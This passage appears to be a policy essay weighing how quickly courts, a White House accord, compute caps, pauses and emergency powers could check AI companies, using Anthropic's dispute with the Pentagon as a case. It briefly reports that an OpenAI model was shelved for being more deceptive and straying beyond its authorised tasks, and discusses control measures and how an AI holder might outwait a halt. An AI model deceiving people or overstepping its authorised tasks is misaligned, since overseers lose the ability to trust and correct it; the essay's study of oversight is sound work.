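| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds a parallel designation | 200 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear that case | 218 |

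The first two dates come from *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026) and from S&P Global, which reported Lin's remark at the hearing that the government's actions did not seem tailored to its stated security concern. Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) gave the government seven days before it took effect, so relief was due 24 days after Anthropic sued and 34 days after the ban.

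That is fast compared with every scheduled channel. But the Pentagon's chief technology officer said at the time that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and Lin could rule on only one. The Washington court later upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority left it to the president and the defense secretary to weigh such risks. The court also delayed its ruling so that Anthropic could ask for a rehearing.

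The dispute was still unresolved in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to hear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Anthropic also had unusual advantages. The government had announced what it was doing, so the notice lag was zero, and Anthropic could afford good lawyers. Judges can't act against a plot until somebody notices it and sues. They are also most reluctant to overrule a government on national security, the reason a government would probably give for taking control of a powerful AI system.

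### The White House accord

Governments can also bargain directly with AI companies instead of going through the legislature. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

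The accord's first deadline is 93 days after the signing, and its second is 124 days after. That is quick compared with California's SB 53, which took longer to pass and then another three months to take effect. But a four-month jump in capability that began on the day of the signing would end just before the standards were due.

The accord is also voluntary. A company that missed a deadline would displease the president but break no law, and a president who likes the company could overlook it. How much the accord helps the other channels depends mostly on the auditors and how much they are allowed to publish. OpenAI already says its four evaluators meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks that may well be true, which suggests that the accord requires little.

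### AI tools for overseers

Hadshar told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not work at AI speed. She wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not just the executive, to have the best AI systems. Some overseers are already using or building AI tools. *Building Political Superintelligence* mentions a member of Congress who finds Claude invaluable for outlining bills, and says that JPMorgan is building an AI system to cast shareholder votes on $7 trillion of its clients' assets.

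These tools would speed up reading and drafting, but those are often a small part of the delay. In Anthropic's lawsuit, 143 days passed between the filing and the hearing on 30 July, and Lin took another 28 days to rule. Even if an AI system had written her opinion in an afternoon, the case would still have taken 143 of its 171 days. Lawyers could write their arguments faster, but the government would still need time to assemble its evidence, and Anthropic would need time to answer it. The South Korean judges deliberated over President Yoon for 38 days, and they presumably spent much of that time persuading one another.

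The tools can also fail in ways that would suit an AI holder. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which AI recommendations on shareholder votes matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could flip them. A company's management could learn to word its statements to influence the software's recommendations. In another experiment, AI agents governing themselves expanded their constitution from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 and got almost nothing done.

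The companies' ownership of the AI tools is harder to fix than either of these. A congressional investigator who used Claude to examine Anthropic would be relying on the company under investigation. The investigator could compare answers from several companies' models, or run an open-weight model on the committee's own computers, though these models are some months behind the best. AI tools would also lose their speed advantage if a person had to approve every decision. *Building Political Superintelligence* suggests keeping human approval for the decisions that matter most, such as releasing a powerful new model. Removing a president or halting a laboratory surely belongs on that list, so AI tools would help least with the most urgent decisions.

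### A one-month pause

Another approach is to give the channels more time. Under one proposal, the United States would commit now to pausing frontier AI development for a month once AI progress crosses a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would use technical benchmarks and economic indicators to decide when that had happened. During the pause, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on issues such as limits on further AI development, new weapons, and protecting democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the United States would probably make the final decisions.

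This would create a decision point that arrives when AI progress requires it instead of on a date fixed years before. It would also give politicians and the public a definite event to respond to, which gradual acceleration does not provide. The United States could give up a month and still lead if it were well over a month ahead. It might even benefit, because rivals invited to negotiate would have less reason to steal its models, cut off its chip supplies or attack first.

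The threshold is the weakest part. If a national pause had depended on a review like METR's of Anthropic's July models, it might have begun almost four months late. A panel could also wrongly declare an intelligence explosion, which would make people slower to believe the next warning.

A month is a short time to write treaties. The conference that produced the United Nations Charter took two months in 1945, working from a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. Governments could draft texts before the threshold was reached, and might do so if they knew a convention was coming. They could also extend the pause. But the plan is designed for an explosion lasting many months, and would come too late if it lasted only weeks. A leader only two months ahead might also refuse to give up half its lead.

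### Limiting the computing power for AI research

Governments could instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research and leave the rest for serving customers. An automated laboratory needs chips for experiments and for running its AI researchers, so a cap would slow it even if its software kept getting better.

If research labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's rough calculation, halving the chips for experiments would cut the speed of software progress by about 29%, because $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$. A four-month jump would then take 5.7 months. To stretch it to twelve months, a regulator would have to cut the chips for experiments to a ninth of their original number. If the cap also covered the chips that run the AI researchers, cutting both to a third would be enough. These figures ignore the feedback from better AI into faster research. A cap would weaken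 that feedback, so the real delay could be longer.

A regulator would need to know what a company's chips are doing, and there is little precedent for that. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI, but outsiders had no way to check whether it kept the promise. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned the following May, saying the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

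### Companies that slow down by choice

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Brinsa writes that Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any promise about pace, and by the end of November he was proposing federal limits on speed.

That month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, even with rivals close behind. But the delay was short, as a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A company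 can also continue its research after shelving a release.

Companies can abandon such commitments, as Anthropic did. Its 2023 safety policy promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause even if competitors did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world would be less safe. It also complained that governments had done little and that no single company could build some of the strongest safeguards. It kept a weaker promise to consider a delay if it were leading the race and the risk of catastrophe were significant.

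The first reason is serious, because a pause by one company may shift the lead without lengthening the window much. But the same reasoning would excuse every company from pausing, and each company judges for itself how reckless its rivals are. The remaining promise relies on a company that is clearly ahead to restrain itself, and that company has the least to fear from a later penalty.

*Building Political Superintelligence* suggests conditional commitments, under which a company would accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work once its competitors did the same. This answers Anthropic's objection, since no company would have to stop alone. But the companies could all wait indefinitely for one another to commit. Someone would also have to check that they had all complied. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious people to do this, if the companies let them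 see enough.

### Who controls the emergency brake?

Any official who can stop an AI company within a day can also stop the wrong one. Trump and Hegseth banned Anthropic in a single day after it refused to support surveillance and autonomous weapons. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record for the ban "slim", but Anthropic needed six months to win that ruling. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A president with a legal power to pause AI laboratories could use it on companies that resisted him and spare the loyal ones.

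Emergency powers have often followed this pattern. In June 1975 an Indian court annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to parliament for campaign offences. Thirteen days later her government declared a state of emergency, arrested her opponents and censored the press. Parliament then postponed the election due in 1976. The emergency lasted 21 months and ended after she called an election and lost.

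Hadshar raises the related worry that strict audits of AI companies for hidden loyalties might only shift the danger from the companies to someone else, such as the government running the audits.

Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard, and they let a power work at full speed until it lapses. How well they work depends on who can renew the power. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one over the 1979 Iran hostage crisis more than forty times. South Africa's constitution is stricter: a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the members. The drawback of expiry dates is that an AI holder who knows when a halt will lapse can wait until then.

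Requiring several people to agree slows a decision, but not by much if the rule doesn't require all of them. Suppose each official is unreachable or wrongly refuses 10% of the time, and a plotter has a 20% chance of winning over each one.

| Who must agree | Chance that a justified halt goes ahead | Chance that a plotter controls the power |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Three of five | 99% | 6% |
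| All five | 59% | under 0.1% |

Requiring three of five officials to agree does better than relying on a single official on both counts, and might take a few hours of phone calls. The figures depend on the officials being independent. If one president appointed all five, winning over one could mean winning over the rest.

Reviewing a decision afterwards also lets it take effect without delay. In an emergency, the US attorney general can order surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a warrant but must apply to a court within seven days. A halt on an AI company could work the same way, lapsing unless a judge confirmed it within a week. A week may be too short for a judge to understand a disputed training run, and an unsure judge might defer to the government, as the Washington appeals court did.

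None of these safeguards makes a government obey a halt on its own AI systems. Officials could order a halt and a court could confirm it, but someone would still have to enter a military data centre and switch off the machines.
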